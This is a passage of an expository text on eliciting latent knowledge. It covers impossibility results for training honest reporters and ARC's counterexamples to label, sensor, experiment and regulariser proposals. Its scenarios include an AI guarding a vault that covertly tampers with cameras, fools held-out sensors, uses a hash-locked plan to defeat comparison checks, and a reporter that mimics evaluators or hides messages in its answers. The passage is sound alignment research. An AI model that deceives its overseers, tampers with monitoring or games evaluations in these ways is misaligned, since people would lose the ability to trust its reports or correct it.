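But evaluators make mistakes, and some are predictable. Friedl and colleagues call a mistake learnable if, given what the agent can see, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. If the evaluator makes such mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. This is because an answer earns 1 if it matches the evaluator's verdict and 0 otherwise, so the best policy on these questions is to give the most likely verdict. By the theorem on capable agents, the agent's own best guess is the true answer, so it says something it does not believe.

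This is the labelling-error argument with no allowance for lost score. The ten fakes in a million cases are enough to rule out an honest agent, because an agent that misses any of the available score doesn't count as robustly capable. But real training rarely reaches a perfect score. An agent that told the truth about the ten fakes would lose only 0.001% of its score, and an inductive bias towards honesty could outweigh that loss. The proof also applies only to questions that the evaluator predictably gets wrong in training. An agent could repeat the evaluator's wrong answers to those questions and still be honest about new cases, although it would fail the strict definition of honesty, which covers every answer an agent gives.

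The impossibility theorem covers an evaluator that makes no such mistakes in training but makes some on another distribution. The proof compares two goals: giving the answer most likely to be true and matching the evaluator's verdict. On the training distributions, the same answer is always best for both goals, so training doesn't distinguish between them. On the other distribution, at least one question has a different best answer for each goal, and the answer that scores 1 on the first goal scores 0 on the second. The lemma then implies that a strategy indifferent between robustly capable agents may output the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

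This proof works as long as the evaluator's most likely verdict in training is always the most likely truth, so random errors by the evaluator do not affect the result. The score developers use measures agreement with the evaluator. An evaluation simulator keeps pursuing that goal when conditions change, while an honest agent departs from it.

Together, the two results make cases that fool the evaluator hard for developers to handle. If developers include these cases in training with the wrong labels, a perfectly capable agent will learn to repeat the mistakes. If they leave the cases out, the training data does not determine how the agent will answer them.

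Friedl and colleagues argue that economists' methods for getting people to reveal private information do not solve this problem, because they take a person's goals as given and reward honesty in the situation at hand. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for example, bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them, and the winner actually receives the object. A deployed reporter may receive no reward for its answers, so it has to have acquired the right goal in training. Rules that reward accurate probability forecasts do not solve the problem either, because they require somebody to find out what actually happened.

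### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem shows only that training may produce a simulator, not how likely this is. It could hold even for a strategy that produced an honest agent 999,999 times in a million.

Indifference between capable agents is also a strong premise. Formally, a strategy is indifferent between two agents if, "for all the developers know", its algorithm may output either. Indifference therefore depends partly on what the developers know. If someone proved that ordinary gradient descent always finds the direct translator, existing training methods would stop being indifferent without any change to their code.

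The paper's abstract claims more broadly that no feedback-based strategy that "depends only on agent behaviour" is certain to produce an honest agent. But a developer might give feedback only on answers and still use an algorithm that reliably settles on simpler networks. If the direct translator were simpler, and the developer knew it, the theorem would not apply to that strategy. The abstract is right about strategies that treat two agents alike whenever they behave alike in training, but training a network on feedback about its behaviour can favour one such agent over the other.

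The lemma applies equally to any goal that coincides with honesty during training, such as that of the reporter that switches to "banana" after a certain date. Christiano and colleagues expect ordinary training techniques to get rid of that reporter. The theorem cannot explain why the human simulator should be harder to get rid of, because indifference excludes any reason to favour one over the other. The case for worrying about the human simulator in particular rests on the informal argument that it may be as natural a solution as the direct translator, or a simpler one.

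Assuming that the agent's model has the same variables as the environment makes the task easier, so an impossibility result that holds under this assumption is more impressive. But the assumption also makes direct translation trivial. If the predictor already has a variable for the theft, an honest reporter only has to read it, while a human simulator has to model a person. A preference for simple reporters might then be enough to get honesty. With an ontology mismatch, the translation could be more complicated than a model of the person, and the same preference could favour the simulator.

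### Predicting a reporter from its past answers

Developers might hope to learn which reporter they have by watching it for longer. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how far an observer can predict an agent's decisions in a new environment from its decisions in the old one. They assume that the agent makes the best decision according to its model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the old environment.

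In one of Bellot and colleagues' examples, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, and has learned exactly how well each works for its present patients. It then has to treat new patients, who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a healthy level. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that fit every observation from the old environment. In one, A works for 80% of the new patients and B for 20%. In the other, A works for 40% and B for 80%. An observer who knows the AI's goal and has a complete record of the old environment still cannot tell which model the AI has, or therefore which treatment it will choose.

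An unknown goal makes prediction harder. Suppose the AI cares about its own concept of recovery instead of the test result that its developers measure. Bellot and colleagues show that without any assumption about how the two are related, past behaviour puts no limits on what the AI will do in a new environment. They then assume that whenever the test result is good, the AI's own measure is also good with a probability of at least α. The AI's preference for one treatment over the other, on a scale from −1 to 1, must then be at least

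α × P(the new condition held and the test result was good) − 1,

where P is the probability in the old environment when the AI chose the first of the two treatments. With α at 0.9, the lower bounds are −0.64 for preferring A to B and −0.82 for preferring B to A. With α at 0 they are both −1, which is no information at all.

The formula suggests that developers might learn little about tampering from a reporter's record. If the new condition is a tampered camera, only the training cases that already involved tampering count towards P. If those make up one case in a thousand, the bound is at best −0.999. Ruling out an answer would require a bound above zero, which this formula never gives. An assumption about when truth and human judgment agree could give tighter bounds, but it would have to hold for the kind of tampering that fools people, and the developers don't know whether it does.

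### Strategies outside the theorem

A strategy can get around the theorem if its developers have a good reason to expect its inductive bias to favour honesty. They might penalise complicated or slow reporters, if they could show that simulating a person is more complicated or slower than translating the predictor's beliefs. They would have to compare how the two reporters compute their answers, since the answers in training are the same.

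Developers could base their feedback on the predictor's internal state as well as on the reporter's behavior. Friedl and colleagues list this among the directions they would like others to pursue. If developers could find the variable that represents the theft, they could reward the reporter for agreeing with it, even in cases that fool every human judge.

Christiano and colleagues point out that the original ambiguity can return here. Someone looking for a neuron that represents "there is a diamond in the room" might find one that represents "a human thinks there is a diamond in the room". If each concept has its own neuron, the connections to other neurons might help tell them apart. But if the concept is a complicated function of many parts of the network, they may be able to construct a function that fits the labels even if the predictor doesn't use it. They would then need a rule for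 choosing between interpretations, much as developers need one for choosing between reporters.

The other way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to improve the evaluator. The theorem assumes at least one distribution outside training on which the evaluator predictably goes wrong, and developers can make such distributions rarer by giving the evaluator more evidence or more help in understanding it. A reporter that simulated the old evaluator would then score worse on the cases the new one gets right. But a reporter that simulated the improved evaluator would not, and the theorem would still apply to it as long as something could fool that evaluator.

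## Better labels, more sensors and new experiments

Developers can improve the evaluator by giving labelers a better view of what happened. Christiano and colleagues examine three sources of better labels, and for each one they find a more capable simulator that also fits the new labels.

### Labels from the person who did the tampering

A trusted person can operate the vault's actuators, try to fool the people watching, and then label the results herself. She knows whether she tampered with the camera because she planned it.

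Christiano and colleagues imagine that people could find a hundred software vulnerabilities in the camera if they looked. The operator thinks of vulnerabilities 7, 9 and 42 and bases her plan on number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody touched the camera. An observer who checks three of the hundred at random will miss the one the operator used 97% of the time, and a reporter that simulates this observer will repeat the mistake. The direct translator will answer correctly as long as the predictor noticed what the operator did.

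But the observer would have understood the trick if the operator had explained it. A reporter could therefore find it by simulating somebody who checks all one hundred vulnerabilities. Perfect inference is infeasible in general (nobody can work out a well-encrypted message by considering every possible text), so Christiano and colleagues suppose that the reporter does the best inference it can with human concepts. They argue that this is enough to ensure that no training case favours the direct translator. If the predictor correctly forecast that the hacked camera would show a normal room, it must have identified the vulnerability, and the reporter can identify it too. If the predictor missed the trick, the direct translator also gets the label wrong.

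The two reporters give different answers when the vault's AI uses a trick that people don't know enough to think of. For example, it might take innocuous-looking actions that corrupt the camera's memory by exploiting a property of transistors that no physicist has discovered. The direct translator would report this, but the improved simulator would not, because it answers as a human operator would. A human who carried out this attack would probably have done so by accident and been as surprised as anyone watching.

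### Labels from people with AI assistants

If the remaining problem is that people don't know enough, AI assistants could teach them. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" to mean all the ordinary ways people improve their understanding of the world, from reading books to running experiments. Assistants might speed this up enough for people to learn about the transistors, use the trick themselves and label the result correctly.

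The assistants could be untrustworthy. Proposals such as debate and iterated amplification are meant to avoid this by breaking a task into smaller and smaller pieces until people can judge each one directly. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these methods work and that the assistants honestly describe what they discover.

They object that gradient descent found the predictor's model because the model fitted the data, and teaching people the same facts need not take the same amount of computation. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second system could easily take much more computation to train. A solution to ELK has to use only a little more computation than training the predictor alone, so developers may reach that limit before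 people have learned everything the predictor knows. The worrying case is then a simulator that gives the answers of the best-informed people developers could produce within the limit. It fits every label those people can give, but it misses any tampering that relies on facts they never learned.

This counterexample depends on an assumption about how efficiently gradient descent learns compared with groups of people doing science. Christiano and colleagues call the assumption plausible but do not try to prove it. They say a builder could defeat the counterexample with a good argument that such groups can learn anything gradient descent can, but nobody playing the builder had one.

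### Ontology mismatch

People could perhaps adopt the predictor's model of the world directly, without doing the science themselves. A speculative method called imitative generalization would search through possible changes to the human Bayes net. For each change, a trained model would estimate what people would predict if they adopted it. The search would keep the change that led to the best predictions, with a penalty for changes that people find improbable. A person with the improved net would then operate the vault and label the results. Because the search uses gradient descent, it might find the same knowledge as the predictor with about the same amount of computation.

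This works only if the new net keeps the old concepts. It can add a theory of transistors, but it must still have variables for "diamond" and "robber", and they must mean the same thing as before. In the worst case, the net that predicts best has no such variables, which is the problem of ontology mismatch.

Suppose the owner thinks in terms of solid objects that stay where they are unless something moves them, but the best predictive net describes only atoms and the empty space between them. The net can forecast the light that will reach the camera, and therefore the video, without any variable for a diamond. If the owner adopts this net, she will predict the video very accurately, but she won't be able to tell from it whether the diamond is in the vault.

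The net still contains the answer. A diamond is many carbon atoms bonded in a particular repeating pattern, so a function could search the vault's atoms for that pattern. The direct translator needs such a function for every human concept. Chemists could write one for diamonds, but nobody knows how to write one for "robber" or "the camera is working" in terms of atoms.

Searching for a function that fits the owner's labels brings back the original ambiguity. Her brain is also made of atoms, so a function that read her beliefs from those atoms would match every label she gave.

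Christiano and colleagues don't think this makes the problem hopeless. They imagine that aliens who are simulating our universe give us the program, a computer that can run it, and the software that turns its state into video. Humanity might have taken tens of thousands of years to discover the program's rules. But with the program, people could watch it produce scenes they recognise and might work out within a few years which parts of it correspond to ordinary objects. The right correspondence might "click into place". This is only a hope that people would recognise it, though, and Christiano and colleagues want a procedure for recognising it that works on any net the breaker proposes.

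Christiano and colleagues use physics mainly as a clear illustration, and they think such a tidy mismatch is unlikely. If it did happen, people would have an unusually good chance of solving it by working out how the new structures make up the old ones. The AI's concepts could also be higher-level than human ones, for example if it made long-range forecasts from alien principles of sociology that left out what individuals want. They worry most about a messy mismatch, in which nobody could describe the AI's concepts as higher-level or lower-level than human ones. When researchers look inside large language models, they recognise some of the structures but fail to recognise many others. The unrecognised structures could be familiar concepts that nobody has yet identified, or thinking that has no short explanation. Christiano and colleagues were unsure whether matching the two sets of concepts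 made up 50% of the remaining difficulty of ELK or 5%.

### Sensors that the predictor was not trained on

The owner could also get better information by installing cameras that watch each other, or by sending someone to visit the vault and write a report. Christiano and colleagues think it is good to have many independent sensors but don't want to depend on them. A capable enough system might defeat them all, and in the worst case it could incapacitate the visitor and write the report itself. They also think it would be dangerous and unstable if the owner had to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

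The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers several cleverer ways of using sensors. In one, the owner installs extra microphones and seismographs but doesn't train the predictor to forecast their readings. People check those readings before labeling each case, and sometimes notice tampering that the camera missed.

Training could then produce a simulator that predicts the readings of all the sensors and gives the answer a person would infer from them. This might not take much more computation than simulating a person who sees only the camera. The predictor may already have information about the extra sensors, either because it detected them or because it can infer from the owner's past behaviour where she put them. The simulator doesn't even have to be right about which sensors exist. If it can't determine whether there is a microphone behind the door,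 it can predict what that microphone would have recorded and include the recording in what the simulated person is given.

### Sensors that nobody has built

The owner could install randomly chosen sensors at random positions, instead of a fixed set of extra sensors, and train a model to predict each reading from a description of the sensor and its position. The Alignment Research Center calls this model Predict+. People could then use it to predict readings from many sensors they never installed, and search those predictions for signs of tampering.

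All of Predict+'s training examples come from real sensors, though, so it may have learned to predict the reading listed beside a description in the dataset. If its evidence rules out any sensor that fits the description, it may infer only that somebody typed something strange into the dataset. The answer people want would require it to reason about a counterfactual situation, which no training example required. Making it assume that the sensor exists might not help, since a model can make very strange predictions when it assumes something against strong evidence. The problem is likely to be worse for a sensor that people obviously could not have built.

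Accurate readings may not be enough either. Suppose the vault's AI has secretly built many tiny machines that replace the objects in the room with fakes. If someone breaks an egg to see whether it is real, the machines play the sound of a cracking shell and assemble a yolk in time for it to fall out. A more realistic AI would look for sensors and tamper with any it found. If there had been a microphone behind the door, the AI would have found it and tampered with it too, so the correct forecast of the microphone's reading is a fake recording.

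These cases matter only if people can't see anything suspicious in the actions that build the machines or disable the sensors. Under the rules of the game, the Alignment Research Center leaves it to the builder to show that this cannot happen.

### Experiments after the event

People could also wait until the vault's AI has acted and then investigate. Suppose the owner believes the diamond is in the room and the sensors are working, and she asks another AI to design an experiment that would prove her wrong. That AI might guide her through building an X-ray machine that shows an empty pedestal.

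Such an experiment may not exist. If the AI has tampered with every sensor that could record the result, and no sequence of actions can repair them, she is like an agent inside a delusion box. The AI might also have tampered with whatever carries out the experiment, so that she sees something different from what the second AI proposed.

She might insist on using the same sensors and actuators as the vault's AI, reasoning that the AI can't ruin them without crippling itself. The Alignment Research Center gives three reasons this could fail. The AI may have built other tools, or copies of itself, and no longer need the originals. It could keep the sensors useful to itself by hiding information in the fine detail of a video that looks harmless to people. Or it might have reasons to tamper even if doing so reduced its own ability to act.

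An experiment can also create the evidence it was meant to find. If the second AI can make any room look suspicious by tampering with the sensors, the owner can't learn anything about what happened earlier from a suspicious result. She could allow only experiments simple enough for her to understand, but then catching a very capable manipulator would depend on her own ingenuity.

### Why the most tampered state can look safest

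A better test might count the steps in the experiment. Revealing existing tampering should take fewer steps than tampering from scratch, so people could suspect tampering in any state where a short sequence of actions makes something look wrong.

The Alignment Research Center uses a simple formula to show how this test could fail. Suppose an AI spends 10N + 100 steps on tampering, and undoing the work to reveal it takes N steps. An AI that makes a simple attempt has N = 10, so it spends 200 steps tampering, and ten steps are enough to reveal it. In an untouched vault, an experimenter who wanted something to look wrong would have to tamper from scratch, which takes 200 steps. The test works well in this case because ten is much less than 200.

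If N is 300, the AI tampers for 3,100 steps, and undoing the tampering takes 300 steps, more than the 200 needed in the untouched vault.

| State of the vault | Steps spent tampering | Steps needed to make something look wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0 | 200 |
| Simple tampering | 200 | 10 |
| More tampering | 1,100 | 100 |
| Extensive tampering | 3,100 | 300 |

The Alignment Research Center's example stops at 1,100 steps of tampering. Undoing that takes only 100 steps, which is fewer than 200, so the test would still catch it. The argument works only if N is above 200, which means more than 2,100 steps of tampering.

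It also works only if the extensive tampering blocks the 200-step route. If an experimenter could still tamper with the last vault and make something look wrong in 200 steps, that vault would look as safe as the untouched one. The test would fail in either case. Using it to choose between plans would be worse than not using it, because it would screen out only the simple attempts at tampering and leave the thorough ones.

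Real tampering may not follow this formula. The test would be sound if undoing the AI's work always took fewer steps than tampering from scratch, however much work the AI had done. The example shows that people would need evidence of this before relying on the test.

### Comparing covert tampering with visible tampering

A plan that tampers covertly may closely resemble one that tampers obviously. To replace the camera's feed, an AI has to specify what the camera will show. If it specified something slightly different, such as a diamond floating in mid-air, anyone watching would know that the feed was false. People could therefore look for small changes to a plan that turn a normal picture into an impossible one, without having to understand how the tampering worked. They could also interrupt a plan partway through, before it disabled the sensors that might reveal the tampering.

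The Alignment Research Center replies with a plan that stops working if anyone changes it. The plan uses a hash, a short code computed from a long sequence, which almost certainly changes if any part of the sequence does. The AI first commits to the hash of its next 50,000 actions, then installs a device that cuts the power to its motors unless its actions match that hash. Changing action 34,279 might otherwise have put an absurd picture on the screen, but the device shuts the AI down and no tampering happens, so people who compare the two plans find nothing wrong with either.

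Few plans would contain such a device, but ordinary complexity could have a similar effect. In a chaotic environment, a different action at step 17 might change which actions are possible at step 140, so a plan for visible tampering would have to differ from the covert plan from the beginning. An AI might be able to recognise an abstract similarity between the two plans even if they look unrelated to a person. If people reject every plan that resembles visible tampering, the covert plans that survive will be the ones people can't match to a visible version.

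A later proposal, by Sam Marks, compares the reporter's answers instead of the plans. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes the contest it came from, which received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes. In the proposal, a robber covers the camera with a screen that shows the diamond. The screen takes a second to go up on the first attempt, and the time halves with each attempt after that. By the tenth, it takes about two thousandths of a second and goes up entirely between two frames.

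Almost nothing in the world changes between the ninth and tenth attempts, so the direct translator reports a theft in both. The human simulator reports a theft in the first nine attempts, then reports that the diamond is safe in the tenth. Training could penalise a reporter whose answers change sharply when the predictor's internal state has barely changed.

A small change in the predictor's state can represent a large change in the world. For example, a predictor might store its beliefs as sentences, and adding the word "not" to a sentence barely changes what is stored but reverses its meaning. The direct translator's answers would then jump constantly, and training might favour the human simulator because its answers change more smoothly. The Alignment Research Center had not found a definition of continuity that avoids this problem.

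### When extra sensors would help

The Alignment Research Center claims only that its counterexamples are possible. It does not estimate how likely they are, and it doubts that anyone expected the proposals to survive every counterexample. Some of the counterexamples require much stronger assumptions than others. The egg and the hash require an extraordinary adversary, but a simulator that accounts for a few extra microphones requires nothing exotic.

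If Christiano and colleagues had to deal with a powerful AI at short notice, they would use many of these methods anyway. They would collect labels from different people who might make different mistakes, use as much AI assistance as possible, and include deliberately tricky cases. They would also train some reporters on data withheld from the predictor, so that the predictor could not reliably infer what the evaluators were able to find out.

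*Some Hacky ELK Ideas* makes a stronger case for held-out sensors by giving up on the reporter. Its predictor forecasts every sensor, including the held-out ones, but the planner's score depends only on the others. The planner chooses

A* = the A that maximises E[u(later readings) | do(A), earlier readings],

where A is a sequence of actions, do(A) means that the vault carries it out, u is the score, and neither set of readings includes the held-out sensors. People then check whether the forecasts for the two groups of sensors agree.

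Suppose, with invented numbers, that one plan has a 95% chance of faking the camera's picture. Another plan also silences a held-out microphone, but the extra work lowers the chance of faking the picture to 94%. The planner picks the first plan, because silencing the microphone doesn't improve a plan's score. The predictor then forecasts a quiet room on the camera and footsteps on the microphone, so the owner can see that something is wrong without asking any questions.

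This argument depends on the planner having no reason to fool the held-out sensors, but the planner might fool them by accident. In the discussion of the proposal, one reader pointed out that a screen placed far from two neighbouring cameras would deceive both. Another added that if the owner holds out a few cameras from a large grid, the easiest way to fool the rest may be a counterfeit diamond, which would also fool the held-out cameras. Held-out sensors are more useful when they measure something quite different, so that faking the picture doesn't fake their readings.

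The check also loses value each time people act on it. If it reveals tampering and they adjust the system until the conflict disappears, they may have found a planner that fools both groups of sensors. The author agreed with a reader who described the method as a way to learn, roughly once, that a solution has failed. Another reader thought it could provide some evidence for several rounds, especially if people responded to a failure by trying a completely different design.

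A thief is harder to handle than the planner because he may want to fool everyone. If he doesn't know the diamond well, the owner can compare its appearance before and after. A tiny flaw missing from the later picture suggests that she is looking at a screen. If the thief can run the predictor himself, he can see what it forecasts and do something else, and *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* suggests assuming that he can't. A thief between these extremes has the real diamond and uses it to generate the false readings. Every sensor would then show the same thing whether or not he had taken it, and the predictor might never distinguish the two cases.

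## Penalising a reporter for how it computes its answers

Two reporters can give identical answers but compute them in very different ways. The human simulator runs the owner's reasoning on a predicted video, while the direct translator looks up facts in the predictor's state and converts them into her terms. If developers could measure something that the simulator's computation has more of, they could penalise it in training without better labels. The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues would not cover this strategy.

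Machine-learning researchers call a measure of this kind a regulariser. Training minimises

loss on answers + λ × penalty,

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. When the labels contain no errors, the two reporters have the same loss on answers, so the one with the smaller penalty wins. Christiano and colleagues work through five penalties and find a counterexample to each, though they have much more confidence in some of the counterexamples than in others.

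### Complexity

A penalty on complexity might favour the direct translator over the human simulator. The simulator has to contain everything the owner believes about how the world works, including what thieves want and how glass breaks. The translator needs only a definition of each of her concepts, such as the diamond, in the predictor's terms. Common techniques such as weight decay, which pushes a network's parameters towards zero, already act roughly as penalties on complexity.

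Developers could widen the gap by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as whether there is a diamond in the room. The translator would then need very few definitions, while the simulator would still need the owner's whole model to answer well. People could also use a narrow reporter they trusted to help train a general one, which would have to agree with it.

The trouble is that the simulator's complexity depends only on the owner's model, while the translator's can grow with the predictor. Suppose the owner asks how many people are in the room, and the predictor reasons about physical fields. The translator has to describe atoms in terms of fields, molecules in terms of atoms, solid objects in terms of molecules, and people in terms of all of these. Each layer makes the translator longer without changing the simulator. Christiano and colleagues admit that physics has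 a limited number of layers, but they think other kinds of ontology mismatch could have the same effect.

Their Game of Life example shows the same growth more precisely. An honest reporter stores the pattern of cells for each kind of object, so doubling the size of the patterns doubles its storage. The simulator stores rules about how objects behave, such as how fast they move and what they decay into, and these rules grow more slowly. For large enough objects, the patterns take up more space than the rules.

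### Computation time

Looking up an answer ought to be faster than working it out from a video, so developers could penalise slow reporters. A very large predictor again makes this difficult, because if it has 10 trillion variables and an answer depends on many of them, even a trivial operation on each will take a while.

But the simulator may slow down too. To match labels from someone who knew about the tampering, it has to make the best inferences it can, and inference can be very slow. The predictor has already done a lot of inference, which the translator can reuse, while the simulator has to start again from the picture. The translator's speed advantage could increase as predictors get larger.

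Whether penalising computation time favours translation over simulation depends on the training cases. If a fixed amount of computation can reproduce the owner's reasoning in every case, translation will be slower than simulation once the predictor is large enough. Adding harder puzzles helps only if the translator can solve them. For example, neither reporter could read an encrypted message on the pedestal, so including one would favour neither. Developers would need cases in which the truth is hard to infer from the video, easy to read from the predictor's state, and known to whoever writes the label.

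Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a dataset like this, but they found the counterexample more hopeful than the earlier ones. They would also settle for the fastest reporter using direct translation as one step and then doing something dishonest with the result, because developers could try to extract the translation. One way might be to have people, with AI assistance, play the training game themselves, using a learned translator and whatever shortcuts scored well. When they wanted the truth, they would use only the translator.

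### Dependence on late variables

The predictor computes the predicted video last. The direct translator answers a question about the diamond by reading the variables for the diamond, which the predictor computed on the way to the video. A reporter that can't answer until the video is ready looks suspicious.

Developers could therefore let the reporter choose which variables to read and penalise it for all the computation used to produce them. They would also have to penalise the reporter's own computation, because otherwise it could read only the earliest variables and redo the rest of the predictor's work without penalty. In one version, the reporter receives only the initial inputs and the random numbers from which the predictor generates an imagined future. It has to recompute anything else it uses, and later variables incur a larger penalty because they depend on more intermediate steps.

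Suppose a thief puts up a fake screen, takes the diamond and leaves, and the screen rips long afterwards. The direct translator can answer "stolen" as soon as the predictor has computed that the theft will happen. The human simulator can give that answer only after the predictor has computed that the screen will rip, because the rip is how the owner will find out.

This works well until a robber starts by tampering with the camera. Christiano and colleagues imagine a very competent robber who rigs the camera to always show a safe diamond, has made sure that the owner will never see a clue, and will steal the diamond only if he can do so undetected. When he finishes with the camera, the predictor has not yet worked out whether he will take the diamond, but it is already settled that the owner won't believe he did.

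A reporter can exploit this. When each additional variable takes a lot of computation, it is worth looking for any argument that already settles the answer, even if the search rarely succeeds. An honest reporter would stop once it found an argument that the diamond will be safe, while a faster one would stop once it found an argument that either the diamond will be safe or the owner will believe it is. Both rules give the right answer in training, where the owner's beliefs are correct.

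The penalty then favours the wrong reporter, as an invented example shows. Suppose the video lasts 60 minutes, and the predictor does 100 units of computation for each minute it simulates. The example leaves out the computation used to look for arguments.

| Case | Direct translator | Human simulator that reads the whole video | Shortcut reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: theft at minute 20, screen rips at minute 50 | "Stolen", 2,000 units | "Stolen", 6,000 units | "Stolen", 2,000 units |
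| Training: camera fixed at minute 5, vault stops the robber at minute 20 | "Safe", 2,000 units | "Safe", 6,000 units | "Safe", 500 units |
| After training: camera fixed at minute 5, theft at minute 20 | "Stolen", 2,000 units | "Safe", 6,000 units | "Safe", 500 units |

Over the two training cases, the translator uses 4,000 units, the ordinary simulator 12,000 and the shortcut reporter 2,500. The penalty eliminates the ordinary simulator, as intended, but selects the shortcut reporter, which misses the theft in the last row. The search for arguments would have to use more than 1,500 units over the two cases to change the result.

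An even broader shortcut is possible if training penalises only answers that the owner is confident are wrong. The reporter can then answer "safe" whenever she is unlikely to be confident of a theft. The vault's own actions, rather than a human robber, could also tamper with the camera first. A planner that relied on this reporter would have a reason to choose those actions, because they lead the reporter to answer "safe".

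Developers could remove the second row's case from the training set, along with any others where the owner's belief is settled before the fact is. But they would first have to recognise those cases, and missing a single kind might be enough to give the shortcut an advantage.

### Working with many predictors

A direct translator is specific to one predictor. For example, it might decide whether there is a diamond in the room by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. In a different predictor, those variables would mean something else, and the translator's answers would be gibberish. The human simulator reads only the video and the actions, so it works with any predictor that represents them in the same way. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter for working with too many predictors, where "working" means that its answers look plausible to a person who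 sees the forecasts.

Counting predictors directly is impossible, but training can estimate how hard it is to find a different, simpler predictor that fits the same reporter. Christiano and colleagues combine this with the penalty on complexity. Measured in bits, the total is roughly

bits needed to describe the reporter + log₂(number of predictors it works with).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that predictors take 1,000 bits to describe, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, while the simulator takes 100 bits and the translator 300. The simulator works with nearly every predictor, so its total is 100 + 1,000, or 1,100. At best, each bit of the translator halves the number of predictors it works with, leaving 2⁷⁰⁰, so its total is 300 + 700, or 1,000. The translator now has the lower total, although it is three times as long, because its description also contains a lot of information about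 the predictor.

A simulator could try to get the same benefit by memorising the predictor and giving nonsense answers whenever it found a different one. A random spot check before each answer would be enough, without checking every variable. This simulator works with only one predictor, but it needs an extra 1,000 bits to store its copy of the predictor, so its total is still 1,100.

The result changes if the predictor is simple. With 50-bit predictors, a simulator that memorises its predictor has a total of 150. The translator can't save more than 50 bits, however specific it is, and its total is 300.

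A predictor can have a short description and still contain an enormous number of variables, for example if it models every atom in the vault using a few physical laws. Christiano and colleagues also use this kind of predictor to argue against the penalties on complexity and computation time. However, a good predictor must also represent how the atoms are likely to be arranged at the start, including those that make up people, and that takes a long description. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this makes the penalty work, because the simulator describes the human part of the world as well as the translator does, but they don't consider the question settled.

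### Inconsistency across inputs

The reporters described so far answer each case separately. People might be able to detect a simulator by comparing its answers across many cases. For example, it might report tampering in one case and deny it in another where the vault did almost exactly the same thing.

Correlations offer a subtler test. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping a thief and a 1% chance of faking the camera's picture. Some of its plans repeatedly access one location in memory, which corrupts nearby memory and is the first step towards taking over the camera. The predictor has learned this, so it gives these plans a 49% chance of tampering. The owner can see the memory accesses but doesn't know what they do, so she keeps her estimate at 1%.

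For these plans, the predictor forecasts a diamond on the screen about half the time. In those cases, the human simulator answers as the owner would. She would think that either the vault stopped the thief or the picture is false, and consider the two equally likely. The human simulator therefore reports a successful defence for 25% of the plans and tampering for 25%, but both for fewer than 1%. If the two reports were independent, they would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports tampering 49% of the time, a successful defence 1% of the time and both about 0.5% of the time, as expected if the two were independent.

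The negative correlation comes from the owner's attempt to explain a picture that she sees far more often than she expected. People could look for such correlations and penalise them. A dishonest reporter would then have to keep its answers consistent across cases without knowing which ones people would compare. This has a precedent in complexity theory, where a weak verifier can check far more claims by questioning two provers that can't communicate with each other than by questioning one.

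Still, a reporter could learn to pass the test by starting from the human simulator's answers, searching for correlations that people might find suspicious, and adjusting the answers until those correlations disappeared. To adjust them in the right direction, it would need to know where the owner's model goes wrong, and finding out by running the predictor many times would be slow. But a model only twice the size of the owner's might reveal the same mistakes. If the predictor were a trillion times the size of the owner's model, a million runs of this intermediate model would take about two millionths of the computation of one predictor run.

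The adjusted answers could even look more consistent than honest ones, since the owner's expectations contain errors. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise consistency checks alone would establish the truth. They also argue that cheating would be fast, but say this argument is far from conclusive.

### The 2022 contest

The Alignment Research Center's contest awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 each and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, a total of $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to withstand every counterexample the organisation had listed so far. The organisation could still refute it with a new counterexample, but only by making a further assumption about the predictor or the world.

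Most entries explored ideas the organisers had already considered. Several of the main families are simple enough to summarise in a table.

| Strategy | Hope | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's hidden state | When two situations produce the same video, only the direct translator's answers differ | The reporter uses the hidden state as a source of random numbers and picks one of the situations a person would consider possible |
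| Penalise reporters that help another network predict people | The human simulator contains a model of a person that the other network can reuse | A scrambled human simulator gives the same answers, but no other network can make use of its parts |
| Penalise sharp changes in answers when the predictor's state barely changes | The direct translator treats two nearly identical robberies alike | A small change in the predictor's state can represent a large change in the world |
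| Limit how many of the predictor's variables the reporter reads | Reading about the diamond takes fewer variables than reading the whole video | Fewer still may be enough to determine what a person will believe |
| Let the predictor hand some of its work to a model of human reasoning | The model can help only if it receives an honest description of the situation | The predictor describes an imaginary computer whose output it wants, and the model works out that output |
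| Hide parts of the video from the reporter | The human simulator can't tell which clues a person saw | The simulator guesses the missing parts and gives the most likely answer |

Sam Marks proposed the penalty on sharp changes, using the example of the robber with the ever-faster screen. The mathematical intuition is that a continuous function can have a discontinuous inverse. What the camera shows changes gradually with what happens in the room, but what a person infers from the camera can jump. Developers might answer the counterexample by training the predictor to use a smoother representation. The Alignment Research Center replies that the world itself may not be smooth, since a slight change in a ball's momentum can abruptly change where it is a few seconds later.

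Some entrants proposed limiting the reporter to a fixed set of the predictor's variables for each question, so that it couldn't search for the earliest sign of what people will believe. This requires the predictor to keep each kind of fact in a predictable place. If it stores a list of sentences in the order it generates them, the one about the diamond might be fourth in one case and nine-hundredth in another. Giving many reporters different random sets of variables avoids that requirement, but if simulation needs far fewer variables than translation, almost every set that allows translation will also allow simulation.

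### Messages hidden in answers

Eighteen prizewinners are listed under the idea of rewarding a reporter whose answers are useful to a second AI. In the most common version, the second AI tries to guess the predictor's internal state from the answers. This improves on rewarding variety. A reporter that uses the internal state to choose answers at random passes on information about that state, but a second AI with limited computing power may be unable to decode it.

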